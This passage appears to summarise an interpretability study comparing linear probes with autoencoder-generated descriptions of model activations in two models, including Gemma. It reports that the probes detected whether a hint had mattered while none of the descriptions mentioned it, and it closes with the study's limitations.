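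Here the activation did contain useful information. A linear probe trained for this purpose ranked a case where the hint had mattered above one where it hadn't about 72 or 73 percent of the time, depending on the set of questions. None of the 465 descriptions mentioned a hint, and no reader of the descriptions gained more than 8 percent. For Gemma, the probe was right 76 to 87 percent of the time, but none of the 630 descriptions mentioned a hint. This is stronger evidence than the conversation test that the descriptions can leave out information the activation holds.

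Both experiments used one autoencoder for each of two models, and one description per activation. The hint experiment looked at only one point in the model's processing, so descriptions from other points might mention the hint. Denamganaï couldn't test claims about what a model plans or intends, because there was no independent way to check them.
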